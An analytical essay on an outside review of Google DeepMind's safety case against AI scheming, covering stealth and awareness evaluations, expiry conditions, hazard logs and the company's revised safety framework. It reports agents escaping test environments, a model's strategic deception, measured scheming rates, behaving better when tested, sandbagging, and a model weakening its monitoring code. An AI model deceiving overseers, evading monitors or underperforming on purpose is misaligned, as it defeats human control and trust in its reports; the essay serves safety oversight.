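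The reviewers mention a more relevant case in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid enormous unauthorised bets. He deliberately deceived the bank, though to make money rather than to cause harm. Nobody can say whether he had "top human-level" stealth, because the safety case does not define the term.

Together, the three cases mean that the claim about people cannot be defended as worded. They also remove the main support for the premise about stealth, but they do not show that the premise is false.

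Some of the reviewers' scenarios need neither ability. In one, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live system, a colleague approves the change, and the new settings later cause a widespread outage. In another, a researcher tests an agent in an environment with too many permissions and an open internet connection. Three months after the review, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents got out of test environments, though without harm on the scale the reviewers had in mind. An accident of this kind is not scheming, but it still counts against the safety case because the top claim covers any severe harm by a misaligned model and does not mention scheming.

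### A four-month safety case and a three-month review

The safety case has a time limit, as its authors expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months. An outside review that began on the day of publication and went at the reviewers' pace would have finished one month before that limit. The actual review came out almost a year after the safety case. Six people working full time could probably have done the same work in about three weeks, so the delay is partly due to limited money and access.

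Testing at fixed intervals also requires a guess about how fast models will improve. Google DeepMind relies on a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It also tests again when it detects a large jump in capability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests in November 2025, and the jump to near-perfect scores on three difficult tests came only three months later. The company is also trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, so ordinary commercial success will weaken the evidence in the safety case.

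The reviewers therefore want the safety case to expire under stated conditions as well as on a set date. For example, a developer could write that it lapses after four months, or sooner if a model consistently solves a fourth awareness test, keeps memories between sessions or gains access to the code that monitors it. The last two conditions would cover changes that don't affect the model's test scores.

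### Starting from hazards

A developer could answer many of the reviewers' points and still write the safety case only after finishing the model. Feakins and colleagues object to this approach in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say frontier developers argue that a model is safe because tests have not found it behaving dangerously. Aircraft makers also test engines, but they justify an aircraft's safety mainly by the decisions they made while designing and building it.

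The paper proposes rebuilding frontier safety cases on ordinary risk management. A developer first lists the hazards and removes those it can. It makes harm from the others less likely or less serious, then records the remaining risk. A named risk owner then accepts that risk or pays for more safeguards. This work starts before training and continues until the developer retires the model.

Their example argument covers two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For weapons, they start from the training data. A developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from it, so the developer trains the model to refuse, adds further training because refusals are imperfect, and records the remaining risk. The example is useful for showing where evidence should come from, but it has no figures for how much each step reduces the risk. Its top goal,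 that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is also about as broad as the claim that Barrett and colleagues criticised.

Applied to scheming, the approach might produce an entry like this one, which is hypothetical.

| Step | Entry for a model that writes software |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model weakens the code that monitors it |
| Removal | The model has no access to that code |
| Reduction | Where it needs access, two engineers must approve each change |
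| Remaining risk | Both engineers miss a harmful change |
| Risk owner | The head of internal security |
| Monitor | Staff plant 60 harmless but faulty changes a year and count how many get through |
| Update trigger | More than three get through, or the model gains new permissions |

None of this depends on the model being bad at stealth, so a better model would not automatically undermine it. The entry also uses a measurement of how well the oversight works instead of the comparison with human employees. If 3 of the 60 planted changes get through, the measured miss rate is 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. Someone would still have to test whether a skilled model could make changes that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

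### Research sketches and numerical targets

Google DeepMind's best defence is that the 2025 paper was early research. The company's framework at the time described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues had also acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Barrett and colleagues accept that the paper's purpose was unclear and that they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. They add that the gaps reflect the state of the field, not just one company's work.

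This defence has weakened since November 2025. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. By then the company was using the argument to interpret a worrying result about a publicly released product, although the original safety case covered internal use and its four-month period had ended. The company had renewed the evidence by rerunning the tests on a similar earlier version of the new model, but it had kept the same premise about what severe harm requires.

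The dispute over numerical targets is more evenly balanced. The reviewers want developers to set a maximum tolerable probability of harm for each hazard. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around 1 in a billion, but they do not specify whether this is per hour, per year or per use. By the arithmetic used for the tunnel camera, demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers themselves say that no known method can demonstrate such a low probability by testing a system from the outside.

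Google DeepMind declines to quantify the risks from AI that automates AI research, because the threats are abstract and uncertain and lack historical data. Feakins and colleagues, who favour established methods, concede that many quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI. They also note that if the harm is human extinction, multiplying probability by severity seems to make the risk infinite, even when the probability is tiny. British safety law instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop adding safeguards when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

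The reviewers had the same difficulty. They could have reported numbers for how strongly the tests supported each claim, but they considered the inputs "highly subjective" and used words such as "moderate" and "weak" instead. Since specialists chose not to quantify that support, it is hard to fault a developer for not calculating the probability of scheming.

A target can be useful before anyone can prove that a system meets it. For weapons risks, Google DeepMind estimates the harm in different scenarios and uses the results, though highly uncertain, to decide which scenarios to examine first. It could do the same for sabotage. Developers can also measure parts of the argument, such as how often reviewers miss a planted fault, without knowing how likely a model is to scheme. A stated target would at least show how far these measurements fall short of it.

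### The framework since April 2026

The review includes no response from Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changes how the company handles stealth and awareness. It came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review.

| | Before | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of stealth and awareness | Critical capability levels, described as exploratory | A lower "tracked" level, for significant but not severe harm |
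| Rule for accepting the risk | No explicit criteria | Safeguards make the risk acceptable, or the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous |
| When a model reaches the level | Approach still under development | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses |

The company previously had no procedure. It now has one that covers internal uses such as building security systems, but requires a safety case only at critical levels. For misalignment, that means a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, or has substantially accelerated AI progress. A model could become stealthy and aware enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", in the framework's words, without triggering a safety case. It is hard to see why losing control would be significant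 but not severe.

The new rule also lets the company accept such a model on the basis of its tendencies, which the 2025 safety case was designed to avoid having to assess. The evidence on tendencies is mixed. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the test pushed them harder. Gemini 3 models also produced more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. Models usually behave better when they recognise a test, so the rates in real work could be higher.

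The framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the company writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the reliance on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind's more recent *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of weapons risks. Another section covers monitoring and preventing misbehaviour by the model. The framework's glossary still cites the May 2025 paper to define a safety case.
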